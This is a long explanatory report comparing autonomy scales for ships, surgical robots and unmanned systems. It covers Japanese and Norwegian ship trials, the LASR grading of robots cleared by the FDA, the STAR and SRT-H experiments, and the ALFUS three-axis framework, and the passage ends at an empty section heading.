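In 2021 the *Yara Birkeland* sailed to Oslo on its maiden voyage, and Kongsberg, which supplied its technology, announced a two-year test that would end with certification as an autonomous ship. The ship entered commercial service in spring 2022 and made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023. By spring 2024 it had completed 175 voyages and carried 21,826 containers. Certification took much longer than planned, which Yara blamed on the slow development of robust technology and the absence of regulations. At the time, Yara expected the trial to be close to completion by early 2026.

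Kongsberg reports that the crew fell from five at launch to three, and the law required people on the bridge at all times. Yara expected to reduce the crew to two once the ship's electrician moved to the remote operations centre in Horten.

The engineer's job moved ashore first because machinery was already largely automated. In 2024 DNV gave approval in principle for a chief engineer in Horten to monitor and control power, ballast water and deck machinery on three ships, according to Kongsberg Maritime. Two of the ships are *Marit* and *Therese*, electric vessels that carry goods for the grocery company ASKO. The engineer normally sees an overview of all three and switches to a "high attention mode" when one needs help.

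Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that remote supervision was approved for one ship in July 2025, expanded to two in October 2025 and tried with all three in February 2026. Bridge teams remained on board. SINTEF reports that by June 2026 the three ships were sailing without a chief engineer on board, and that *Marit* had a crew of two while awaiting final approval. The operators next want permission to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain.

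A demonstration in the Oslofjord in May 2026 tested the later stage, in which one shore crew manages several ships. If more than one ship runs into difficulty at the same time, the crew hands responsibility for some of them to another team. This limits how much the arrangement can reduce staffing, since other people must be available to take over.

### Japan: "Level 4" with a crew on board

Japan's MEGURI2040 programme began in February 2020 with funding from The Nippon Foundation, a philanthropic organisation that wants autonomous ships to make up half of domestic shipping by 2040. Six ships ran trials in early 2022, including a voyage of about 750 kilometres from Tomakomai to Oarai that lasted more than 18 hours. Four ships then entered commercial service, as The Nippon Foundation (2026) told IMO's safety committee in May.

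| Ship | Type and gross tonnage | Route | Passed government inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto* | Passenger ferry, 942 | Shin-Okayama to Shodoshima | 5 December 2025 |
| *Genbu* | Container ship, 5,689 | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | 28 January 2026 |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Vehicle and cargo ship, 11,413 | Kushiro to Hitachi | 9 February 2026 |
| *Mikage* | Container ship, 749 | Kobe to Nagoya | 25 March 2026 |

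*Genbu* was new, and the other three are existing ships with added equipment. The government inspects each ship twice, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2025). A ship that passes the first inspection, at the design stage, becomes an "initial MASS", on which people must still intervene in every task of the automated navigation system. It may operate as an autonomous ship only after passing the second, which checks that parts such as the sensors and the collision-avoidance planner work properly. *Olympia Dream Seto* passed the first inspection in July 2025 and the second in December.

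The Foundation describes all four ships as "Level 4", a level for cars. It borrowed the term "for convenience" while IMO was still discussing definitions for ships, according to a note to The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026). A Level 4 ship can navigate by itself in certain areas and conditions, but may still have crew on board. Experienced crew stay on *Olympia Dream Seto* and can override the system in an emergency, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* (2026). Because these seafarers are ready to take control, the ferry also fits IMO's Degree 1.

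The Nippon Foundation's wording is also confusing. Its *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) credits *Hokuren Maru No. 2* with "fully crewless operations", yet the programme's stated benefits include a lighter workload for crews. The Foundation's announcements give no crew numbers, so they don't show that automation has let any of the four ships sail with fewer people.

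A ship can enter service before it operates at its intended level of autonomy. *Olympia Dream Seto* began commercial voyages with its autonomous functions on 11 December 2025, but in January 2026 the Foundation expected Level 4 operation to start only by the end of March, as the crew became more familiar with the system. Japan's transport ministry is analysing data from the four ships and aims to have the conditions for full-fledged commercial navigation in place by around 2030.

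## Surgical robots: six levels that researchers use and regulators do not

Surgical robots have a single scale of autonomy, as metros do, but theirs comes from researchers, who published it in a 2017 editorial, *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues). According to *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues), they modelled it on the driving levels for cars. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell these robots in the United States, does not use the scale.

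### From no autonomy to full autonomy

The descriptions below follow the summary in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* by Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022). Their team built the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which sews bowel.

| Level | What the robot does | Device or experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements | The da Vinci, which surgeons steer from a console |
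| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restrains the surgeon, who stays in continuous control | Mako, used to replace joints |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs a task that the surgeon starts | An early STAR, which sewed pig bowel held outside the body |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes plans and carries out the one the surgeon selects or approves | A later STAR, which sewed bowel inside the body |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises | No agreed example |
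| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation without a person | None |

A row of stitches shows how the middle levels differ. At Level 2, the surgeon decides where the row should run and starts the robot. At Level 3, the robot measures the tissue and proposes two rows, and the surgeon picks one. At Level 4, the robot would pick the row and the surgeon would watch. The needle could make the same movements at all three levels, so someone who saw only the sewing could not tell the level.

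The editorial, as quoted in the blog post *Autonomy for surgical robots* (2017), places even robots that scale down the surgeon's hand movements at Level 0, because the result is still the movement the surgeon wanted.

### Haidegger's refinement and the "degree of autonomy"

Saeidi and colleagues considered these categories too broad to separate neighbouring levels. They turned to Haidegger's *Autonomy for Surgical Robots* (2019), which kept six levels but linked them to how much of the operation the robot performs. At Level 2 the robot completes one task or part of a task. At Level 3, which Haidegger calls "supervised autonomy", it completes most of a procedure and makes minor decisions. At Level 4 it carries out a complete procedure from a plan that a person has approved.

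This changes the grades of some robots, such as one that plans a cavity in a thigh bone for an artificial hip and mills it after the surgeon approves the plan. Yang and colleagues would put this robot at Level 3 because of that approval. Under Haidegger's wording, it could be Level 4 if the milling counts as a complete procedure, or Level 2 if it counts as one task within a hip replacement.

The IEC, which also publishes the metro standards, issued a technical report on medical equipment, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, in 2017. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, it defines a "degree of autonomy" using four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. Like the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, these functions need separate answers, which Haidegger's scale condenses into one number. A robot with a degree of zero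 can still perform low-level functions such as motor control and calculating the position of its arm. Haidegger excludes these in *Scaling the Autonomy of Surgical Robots* because otherwise hardly any robot could score zero.

### Why the proposers wanted levels

Yang argued that a classification would help regulators decide how closely to examine each robot. As The Register's *Accept for a second that robot surgeons exist* (2017) summarised it, the levels define what a machine can do, and more complex designs should go through more review and testing. Yang and colleagues also wanted regulators to consider the context in which a robot is used.

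Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, explain that a Level 4 or 5 robot might count as practising medicine because it makes decisions independently. In the United States the FDA regulates devices, while medical societies do more to oversee medical practice. A robot that chose its own surgical plan would therefore need some kind of assessment from both, and Lee and colleagues want the societies, regulators and engineers to work out how to do this.

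Responsibility is simpler at Level 0. Attanasio and colleagues report that Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci, has been able to claim that the surgeon bears all responsibility unless the equipment fails. More than 3,000 people had sued the company by 2016, but only two cases reached trial. A manufacturer would struggle to make the same claim about a cut that its robot had planned, though a surgeon who approved the plan would presumably still share responsibility.

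### Grading the robots that the FDA cleared

Lee and colleagues assessed what levels of autonomy surgical robots on the American market had reached. They downloaded the FDA's decisions since January 2015 from two of its approval databases, searched a third database, which lists device identifiers, and repeated the process in December 2023. One researcher screened 37,981 records and read 6,445 reports, then grouped 1,620 of them under 49 robots. The study counted new and old versions of a robot as one, so the 49 include 15 that the FDA had first cleared before 2015.

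The review included only robots with a computer-controlled mechanism that moves or positions an invasive instrument. This excluded radiotherapy robots such as the CyberKnife, which destroys tumours without an incision. Saeidi and colleagues consider the CyberKnife's autonomous capabilities the most advanced in use, so the review may understate the autonomy of robots already treating patients.

Lee and colleagues call their scale Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR). It combines the editorial's levels with the IEC's four functions and advice from surgeons.

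| LASR level | Who draws up the plan | Who chooses it | Who carries it out | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, without a robot | Not included |
| 1 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot's help | 42 (86%) |
| 2 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot, for a preprogrammed task | 4 (8%) |
| 3 | Robot proposes options | Surgeon selects or revises | Robot | 3 (6%) |
| 4 | Robot | Robot, with the surgeon's approval | Robot, which may ask for help | 0 |
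| 5 | Robot | Robot | Robot | 0 |

The original scale, by Yang and colleagues, puts surgeon-steered robots at Level 0, but LASR puts them at Level 1 and reserves Level 0 for surgery without robots. The difference has caused some confusion, and two 2026 papers grade much the same machines differently. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review, puts most commercial systems at Level 0, while *Surgery 4.0* puts most robotic surgery at Level 1.

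A robot's LASR level is based on the most autonomous thing it can do, even if that is a small part of its work. The Senhance is at Level 2 partly because it can control its own camera, where an error might briefly spoil the surgeon's view. The AquaBeam is also at Level 2, but it removes prostate tissue with a waterjet, and an error could permanently injure the patient. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that levels do not fully classify risk, because risk depends on the procedure.

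### The three robots at Level 3

TSolution One mills bone for hip and knee replacements, ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplants, and iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 helps take prostate biopsies. The FDA first cleared TSolution One in 2015 and the other two in 2011. Bone and scalp suit robots better than most organs do, since a surgeon can plan on a scan of a rigid bone and expect the bone to keep its shape.

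All three grades are open to dispute. LASR requires a Level 3 robot to monitor the surgical site constantly and update its strategy. ARTAS iX comes closest, because it tracks each follicle and adjusts when the patient moves. TSolution One prepares the bone automatically, but Lee and colleagues list no such updating among its features, and the surgeon watches the cutting tool to make sure it works properly. Attanasio and colleagues would call a machine "automatic" if it can make only small adjustments to a fixed plan, and "autonomous" only if it can replan when conditions change a lot.

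Mona Lisa proposes a biopsy plan and positions a guide to aim the needle, but it does not insert the needle. It therefore carries out the biopsy only if aiming the needle is enough to count.

Other researchers grade the same kind of machine higher. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4 because the robot removes tissue by itself once the surgeon has validated the plan. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* repeats the 6% figure but describes Level 3 robots as able to suture or manipulate tissue, although none of the three robots behind that figure sutures. A reader who knew only the level and the percentage could easily conclude that the FDA had cleared robots that suture by themselves.

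The evidence for the grades is also uneven, because Lee and colleagues used manufacturers' websites as well as FDA documents. The manufacturers of ARTAS iX and two other robots advertised artificial intelligence or machine learning that did not appear in the FDA summaries. Machine learning appeared in the FDA documents for only two of the 49 robots, Senhance and Cirq.

### What the FDA decides on instead

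The FDA looks at what a robot is for, how much harm it could do and whether an equivalent device is already on the market. Since 2015 it has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", on the grounds that surgeons must control the instruments directly and continuously. That description fits the da Vinci much better than it fits a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches.

A manufacturer can take one of three routes:

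- In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called the predicate. It usually relies on non-clinical tests. The FDA cleared 44 of the 49 robots this way.
- A De Novo request is for a device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. The FDA classifies the device by its risk, and later manufacturers can use it as a predicate. The other five robots came through this route.
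- Premarket approval is the strictest route and applies to Class III devices, which carry high risk.

The FDA put all 49 robots in Class II, the moderate-risk category. It had set the precedent in 1993 by clearing AESOP, a voice-controlled arm that held a camera.

Robots with more autonomy did not go through a stricter regulatory route. The FDA cleared all three Level 3 robots through 510(k), as equivalents of earlier devices. Of the five robots that went through De Novo, the AquaBeam was at Level 2 and the other four were at Level 1. Clinical data were more common at higher levels, even though the FDA did not use the scale. Lee and colleagues found clinical data for all three Level 3 robots, three of the four at Level 2 and 13 of the 42 at Level 1. There are too few robots at the higher levels to establish a pattern.

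Under the 510(k) route, each new device needs to resemble only its predicate, so a series of small changes can produce a device very different from the one the FDA first examined. Lee and colleagues call this weakness "predicate creep", and it could matter more as robots do more. For example, one robot might hold the camera, its successor might also move the camera to follow the instruments, and a third might also hold back tissue to improve the view. Each new robot might count as equivalent to the one before, although the third does something to the patient that the first did not.

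Lee and colleagues suggest using LASR to help define equivalence. Another possibility is to place Level 4 and 5 robots in Class III. That would ensure a rigorous review, but it would require much more time and money from manufacturers, which large companies could manage more easily than small ones.

Recent FDA guidance has changed how manufacturers may update devices that use AI. *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a 2025 draft by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues for a society of American surgeons, describes the final guidance on "predetermined change control plans". In such a plan, a manufacturer lists the modifications it expects to make, explains how it will test them and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The plan does not replace risk class or equivalence, and none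 of its three parts is a level of autonomy.

Guzman and colleagues propose three tiers of risk instead. Their highest tier would include any technology that can start an irreversible action on its own. But their examples for that tier include the Versius, a robot that surgeons steer, so the tier doesn't correspond to a high level of autonomy either.

### STAR: sewing bowel in pigs

Most of the evidence for autonomy in soft tissue comes from experiments. Bowel stretches, slips and moves with each breath, so a robot cannot simply follow a plan based on yesterday's scan. STAR joins two ends of bowel through small incisions, and its basic routine works as follows:

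1. A camera tracks fluorescent markers on the bowel and waits for a pause in the patient's breathing.
2. STAR maps the tissue in three dimensions and generates two plans for the stitches, one of them with extra stitches at the corners. It discards any plan that would make the tool collide with the tissue.
3. The operator chooses a plan.
4. STAR places a stitch, waits while an assistant clears the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
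5. It maps the tissue again. If the tissue has moved more than 3 millimetres, it asks the operator to start a new plan.

If STAR misses a stitch, the operator adjusts its position and repeats the stitch. Saeidi and colleagues first compared STAR with surgeons on artificial bowel that moved as if the patient were breathing. Four surgeons each used both a da Vinci robot and hand-held instruments.

| | STAR | Surgeons with a da Vinci | Surgeons with hand-held instruments |
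|---|---|---|---|
| Bowels joined | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Needle corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Variation in stitch spacing | 26% | 41% | 45% |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 32 minutes | 51 minutes |

STAR was more consistent than either group, though considerably slower than surgeons using a da Vinci. Consistency matters because evenly spaced stitches help prevent leaks. STAR placed 83% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, and the operator had to correct the rest.

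The researchers then used STAR on four live pigs and monitored them for a week. A surgeon performed the same operation on a fifth pig with hand-held instruments. Afterwards the researchers pumped up each join until it leaked or reached 1.2 pounds per square inch (psi), where they stopped to preserve the tissue.

| | STAR, pig 1 | STAR, pig 2 | STAR, pig 3 | STAR, pig 4 | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
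| Pressure reached (psi) | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Stitches | 24 | 17 | 24 | 21 | 21 |
| Corrections | 4 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| Time (minutes) | 60 | 56 | 66 | 67 | 26 |

Saeidi and colleagues concluded that STAR could match expert surgeons on measures including leak-free joins. The pressure results support a weaker conclusion, because two of STAR's four joins failed at less than a fifth of the pressure that the surgeon's join withstood. With only one pig for comparison, nobody can tell whether that difference was due to chance. The tissue had healed similarly in all five pigs.

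STAR also had less autonomy in the pigs than on the artificial bowel. For safety, the operator had to fine-tune its position before the first stitch and approve firing the needle, and STAR offered fewer plans. Its share of correct first attempts fell to 66%. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* places STAR at Level 3 and describes it as needing only a person's approval of the plan, which fits the bench tests better than the operations on live animals.

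### SRT-H: eight gallbladders outside the body

STAR's engineers programmed much of its procedure. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a robot on demonstrations. They tested it on the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal, using pig organs outside the body. The robot completed these steps without human help on all eight gallbladders, none of which had been used in its training.

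SRT-H has two neural networks: a planning network that gives instructions in ordinary words, and another that turns them into movements. If a gripper misses, the planning network can switch from the task to a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". In one case the robot was about to put a clip on two tubes at once, and the planning network redirected it to one. The researchers taught it to recover by starting some demonstrations from a mistake, according to the project's page for *SRT-H* (2025). In all, they collected about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders.

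Recovery from errors matters because small risks accumulate over an operation. A robot that performs each of ten steps correctly 95% of the time and cannot recover from errors will complete all ten only about 60% of the time.

Eight successes in a row are impressive but leave the failure rate very uncertain. A robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten would have about a 6% chance of succeeding on eight in a row. Organs outside the body also don't bleed or move with breathing. The researchers used red dye to imitate the look of blood, which tests the robot's vision but not its ability to stop a haemorrhage. According to Electronics360, SRT-H was slower than a surgeon but achieved comparable results.

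The experiment is also hard to grade. SRT-H chose its own next step and corrected its own errors, which resembles Level 4 if the level depends on who decides. But it performed only part of an operation, which is closer to Level 2 on Haidegger's scale. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by calling the robot's ability "step-level autonomy".

### Learned robots in live animals

Researchers have since tested robots that learn, rather than follow programmed routines, on live animals. The Chinese University of Hong Kong announced that its team trained a robot in simulation and then had it hold back tissue, pick up gauze and clip blood vessels in a live animal. These are useful tasks for an assistant, and the university describes the robot as a possible third hand for the surgeon. MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics completes worlds first clinical validation of autonomous surgery* reports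 that the animal was a single pig weighing about 30 kilograms, so "clinical" overstates the test.

In 2026 *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* described a robot that controlled the camera while surgeons removed kidneys from live pigs. The robot could follow an entire operation because the surgeons did all the cutting.

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, went further by letting a learned system cut. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. A neural network trained on these recordings then controlled two robotic arms in four other rabbits, using an electric current to cut the tissue.

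The robot completed the procedure in three rabbits. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot at the handover, before the network had done anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

The robot's part lasted only 34, 17 and 15 seconds in the three successful cases. In each rabbit, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to indicate the phase of the procedure. The researchers had built software to recognise the phases, but its result matched the surgeon's only about a quarter of the time. Yee and colleagues call the arrangement "shared autonomy" and do not claim full autonomy. It is perhaps closest to Level 2, since the surgeon decided what to do next.

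They compared versions of the network by how closely each predicted a surgeon's recorded movements and how often each dangerously strained the entry port in simulated operations. As they retrained more of the network's vision component, the predictions improved slightly, but the share of operations with a dangerous strain rose from 6% to 69%. A manufacturer that reported only prediction accuracy to a regulator would have made the version that strained the port most often look best. Guzman and colleagues have a similar worry about approval based on technical benchmarks that may not reflect what happens to patients.

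### How little of the evidence comes from live tissue

These animal experiments are exceptions. A 2023 scoping review covering January 2010 to May 2022 identified 129 studies of AI for use during robotic surgery. Three quarters of the applications were at Level 1 and 23% were at Level 2. Only two studies reached Level 3.

| Where researchers tested the application | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
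| Computer simulation or inorganic models | 116 | 90% |
| Animal or other organic tissue outside the body | 9 | 7% |
| Live pigs | 4 | 3% |
| Human patients | 0 | 0% |

The count covers AI rather than all automation, so it doesn't conflict with the use of bone-milling robots on patients. It also predates SRT-H and the rabbit experiments, but the overall state of the field has not changed much since. *From the operating room to the cloud*, a review from October 2026, still describes the evidence for autonomous surgery with AI as mostly preclinical. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, which covers work up to March 2026, found some clinical studies, but their robots, tasks and measures varied too much for the results to be combined.

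Progress is faster where the anatomy is rigid. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a robot that plans the position of dental implants, drills the bone and inserts the implants while tracking small movements of the patient's head. Its success is encouraging for dentistry but is weak evidence that robots could operate on bowel, which has no fixed shape to track.

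### What a trial on patients would have to show

A trial would need to measure what happens to patients. Uniform stitches give reason to expect fewer leaks, but two joins were weak in the pigs STAR operated on, so researchers should count leaks directly. For a bowel operation, they would also count infections, repeat operations and deaths, and compare the results with those of surgeons doing the same procedure. Guzman and colleagues call for rigorous randomised trials of high-risk systems that also examine how well hospitals can put the systems to use.

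The trial would have to be far larger than any of the animal experiments. If 300 patients had surgery without a particular serious injury, researchers could be about 95% confident that its true rate was below 1%. To show a rate below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 such patients. Even a large trial could therefore miss an injury that surgeons already cause very rarely, so regulators would have to keep monitoring the robot after approval.

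Researchers would also have to test the robot at the level at which hospitals would use it. If an operator approves every stitch during the trial, good results don't show that the robot can work alone from an approved plan. If a surgeon has to step in during one in five operations, the robot might have excellent outcomes and still be unfit for a higher level. The trial report should therefore record how often people intervened, why, and what would probably have happened otherwise.

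Patients in a trial should vary in anatomy, scarring and bleeding as much as they do in ordinary practice. Results from one operation would not automatically apply to another. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* says autonomy is likely to take longer to reach chest surgery because surgeons there work close to major blood vessels while the lungs move. It also calls for mechanisms that safely stop a failing robot in real time. A trial could test these by obscuring the camera or interrupting a sensor, first in models and animals, and checking whether the robot stops before it injures anything. Stopping may not be enough if the robot has just cut an artery, so a surgeon would still have to be able to reach the bleeding in time.

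## Unmanned systems: measuring autonomy on several axes

Unmanned systems vary more than surgical robots, which all work on patients. They include bomb-disposal robots, submarines and drones that circle for weeks, and their tasks and surroundings differ so much that a group of American engineers gave up on grading them with one number. The best-known early scheme, the Air Force Research Laboratory's autonomous control levels, did use a single scale.

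### The Air Force's eleven levels

Bruce Clough, who worked at the laboratory, described the scale's development in a paper in *Measuring the Performance and Intelligence of Systems* (2002), the proceedings of a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The laboratory wanted to measure the progress of its research on unmanned aircraft. It already had four levels of human involvement, from remotely piloted to fully autonomous, but needed finer steps.

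Its engineers first tried three axes, partly because managers liked seeing each aircraft as an area on a chart. But one axis mixed up cooperation with communication, and the chart left no room for aircraft that pursue strategic aims. One engineer then pointed out that the software was replacing a pilot, so they could measure it as they would a pilot. They dropped the three axes and described each level under four headings: observe, orient, decide and act. These headings come from the "OODA loop", which the military theorist John Boyd developed to show how to get ahead of an enemy's decisions. The headings closely resemble the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. Clough at first missed that line of research because he searched for "autonomy" rather than "teleoperation".

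At Level 0 on the chart, a person flies the aircraft remotely. At Level 2, the aircraft can detect a fault and switch to a plan loaded in advance, and at Level 4 it can replan its own route. From Level 5 up, the levels describe groups of aircraft that carry out a plan together. Near the top, a group receives only a strategic goal and may choose its own targets. An aircraft that always flies alone can therefore hardly be rated above Level 4, however little help it needs.

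The Defense Department published the levels in its 2001 roadmap for unmanned aircraft, and other military laboratories began using them. NASA was planning high-altitude aircraft that would track storms or watch volcanoes for days or weeks, and found the Air Force's levels "too many and too nuanced" for such missions, according to Young, Yetter and Guynn in *System Analysis Applied to Autonomy*. It instead adopted six levels and tied them to "hands-on-time", the share of a pilot's time needed to operate the aircraft safely. The nominal share is 100% at Level 0, 80% at Level 1, 50% at Level 2, 20% at Level 3 and less than 5% at Level 4. At Level 5, several aircraft work together with no more than one operator between them.

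Hands-on time has the advantage that an observer can measure it with a stopwatch. But Level 5 does not really continue the sequence, because five Level 3 aircraft that each take up 20% of an operator's time could form a Level 5 team without any of them becoming more autonomous. The operator might also be unable to cope if all five needed help at once.

### The washing machine

In July 2003, NIST brought together engineers from several government departments to agree on common definitions of autonomy levels, which the government would use in contracts and evaluations. NIST's *Meeting Report for the First Federal Agencies Ad Hoc Working Group Meeting* (2003) says they examined five existing schemes, including the Air Force's, and agreed on none. Doug Gage, of the defence research agency DARPA, suggested a vector, meaning several numbers side by side. Others replied that soldiers relate better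 to plain numbers, and the group also wanted a simple scale up to 10 for commanders and executives.

The engineers agreed that a washing machine should not count as highly autonomous. By NASA's measure of hands-on time, it would be at Level 4 because it needs no human interaction during a wash, but it only repeats a few simple tasks inside a closed drum. A robot searching a collapsed building might need an operator half the time and still do much more on its own.

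The group held 17 workshops by 2007 and produced a framework called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, describe a system along three axes:

- Mission complexity is how difficult the system's tasks are.
- Environmental complexity is how difficult its surroundings are.
- Human independence is how far it can manage without people.

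The group originally called the whole model "levels of autonomy". It later renamed the model "contextual autonomous capability" and kept "level of autonomy" for the human independence axis alone. That axis was first called "human-robot interaction", but the group reversed it so that a higher score would mean more capability on all three axes.

An article in eVTOL News instead favours a definition that ignores task complexity and considers only whether a user is supervising and is able and willing to intervene. This definition is much easier to apply, but it would also classify a washing machine as autonomous whenever it runs unsupervised.

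### What ALFUS measures on each axis

Each axis has its own metrics, most of which an evaluator would score on a scale such as 0 to 10.

| Axis | Main metrics |
|---|---|
| Mission complexity | Number of subtasks and levels of command; uncertainty and precision of the tasks; number of decisions; collaboration; planning during the mission; awareness of the situation |
| Environmental complexity | Share of possible moves that work; how fast conditions change; how easily the machine can recognise objects; terrain, weather, traffic and radio interference |
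| Human independence | Share of mission time in which people intervene; share of the plan that people make; type of instruction they give; whether the machine starts communication; operator's workload |

A large mission is not necessarily the most complex. Huang and colleagues note that a single vehicle negotiating busy traffic may have a complex task, because it needs a lot of knowledge and faces a lot of uncertainty.

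Human independence depends on both the type and the amount of instruction an operator gives. An operator might control individual motors, choose a route, set a tactical goal or only assign a mission, so two operators who each spend ten minutes an hour on a robot could be doing very different jobs. Workload is harder to score, and Huang and colleagues wondered whether to measure it by screens, mouse clicks or how long the operator can look away.

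One proposed measure of environmental complexity divides the number of moves a robot could make by the number that would achieve its goal. In an open field every move works, so the result is 1. If a robot can choose among eight directions and only two are passable, the result is 4. If no direction works, the complexity is infinite.

This ratio can be 1 for both a railway and a tunnel through rubble, though the tunnel may be far harder to get through. Huang and colleagues therefore added a separate level of difficulty, which depends partly on clearance. For example, a bridge only 5% wider than the vehicle would be "highly restrictive".

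They also drafted a summary for people who don't need the individual metrics. In simplified form, it runs as follows.

| Range | Mission | Environment | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Simplest tasks | Static and simple | Control the machine remotely |
| Low | Skills of one subsystem | Static and simple | Make decisions and set waypoints, for 66–95% of the time |
| Middle | Tasks for one vehicle | Changing but simple | Approve decisions and set tactical goals, for 36–65% of the time |
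| High | Tasks for a team | Complex, fast-changing and hostile | Set strategic goals, for 6–35% of the time |
| Highest | Missions for several teams | Most uncertain, with least room for error | Hardly interact |

A washing machine would fall in one of the highest ranges for independence from people, but in one of the lowest for the complexity of its mission and environment.

### From metric scores to axis scores

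To calculate an axis score, an evaluator works up from small tasks:

1. Choose the relevant metrics and give each a weight.
2. Break the mission into subtasks that are small enough to score.
3. Score each subtask on each metric.
4. Take a weighted average of the metric scores for each subtask, then combine the subtasks into larger tasks, and so on up to the whole mission.

In the group's example, a vehicle has to move to a standoff position during a reconnaissance mission. It scores 6 on one metric, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2. The result is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8.

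This formula divides by the number of metrics, whereas an ordinary weighted average divides by the sum of the weights, which would give 7.1. Under the group's formula, two perfect scores of 10 would produce 11. Huang and colleagues left open whether the weights should add up to a fixed total. Elsewhere they limited users to weights of 0 and 1 until the group had written guidelines, a restriction that rules out the 1.2 in their own example.

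An average can also hide a serious weakness. A robot that perceives its surroundings poorly can't carry out sophisticated tactics, however good its planning software is. In such cases, Huang and colleagues suggest taking the lower of the two scores.

An evaluator could also average the scores on the three axes. Huang and colleagues allow this but call the result "probably an over-simplified index".

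### Two imaginary robots

An example with invented scores shows why. One robot searches rubble with a lot of help from its operator, and the other patrols a warehouse almost by itself.

| Axis | Metric, scored from 0 to 10 | Rubble robot | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | Planning during the mission | 4 | 6 |
| Mission complexity | Collaboration | 8 | 2 |
| Environmental complexity | Obstacles | 9 | 3 |
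| Environmental complexity | Changes in the surroundings | 5 | 5 |
| Human independence | Time without an operator | 4 | 8 |
| Human independence | Planning without an operator | 2 | 10 |

Suppose one evaluator weights all metrics equally, while another gives obstacles three times the weight of changes in the surroundings. Both divide the weighted total for each axis by the sum of its weights, then average the three axes.

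| | Rubble robot, equal weights | Warehouse robot, equal weights | Rubble robot, obstacles × 3 | Warehouse robot, obstacles × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Environmental complexity | 7 | 4 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Human independence | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Combined index | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

The first evaluator ranks the warehouse robot higher and the second ranks the rubble robot higher, though both are rating the same two robots. Reporting the axes separately reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. If planning counted four times as much as collaboration, the warehouse robot would overtake the rubble robot on mission complexity as well, by 5.2 to 4.8.

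The axis scores are more useful than the combined index for matching a robot to a job. Huang and colleagues expect the risk to grow with the gap between what a mission requires and what the robot can do on any axis. Suppose a search requires at least 5 for mission complexity, 6 for environmental complexity and 2 for human independence. With equal weights, the rubble robot meets all three requirements and the warehouse robot fails two. For a night patrol that requires at least 3, 3 and 8, only the warehouse robot qualifies. A buyer who relied on the combined index would have chosen the warehouse robot for both jobs.

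### What the authors left unresolved

Huang and colleagues acknowledged that much work remained, including settling whether the three axes were independent. Every mission takes place in an environment, so an evaluator could count a blocked road as part of either one. The group considered merging the mission and environment axes but kept them separate so that people would consider both.

They also disagreed about whether a mission becomes less complex when a person does part of it. Some argued that people and machines break tasks down differently, while others argued that the requirements stay the same whoever does the work.

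Comparing different kinds of machine was harder still. Someone asked whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a fully autonomous robot. Neither needs an operator, so on human independence alone the answer might be yes. A large ground vehicle can cross wide ditches but not narrow bridges, so it is unclear whether it is more or less capable than a small one. These problems are a reason to compare only machines of the same type or with the same mission, but the group had no rules for defining those categories.

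Even simple physical measurements were difficult. Clay may be easy to drive on until heavy rain makes it almost impassable, so a score for clay means little unless it specifies the weather. A complete score for a machine might require breaking down every mission it could perform in every environment, which Huang and colleagues expected to take an enormous effort.

### Who used ALFUS

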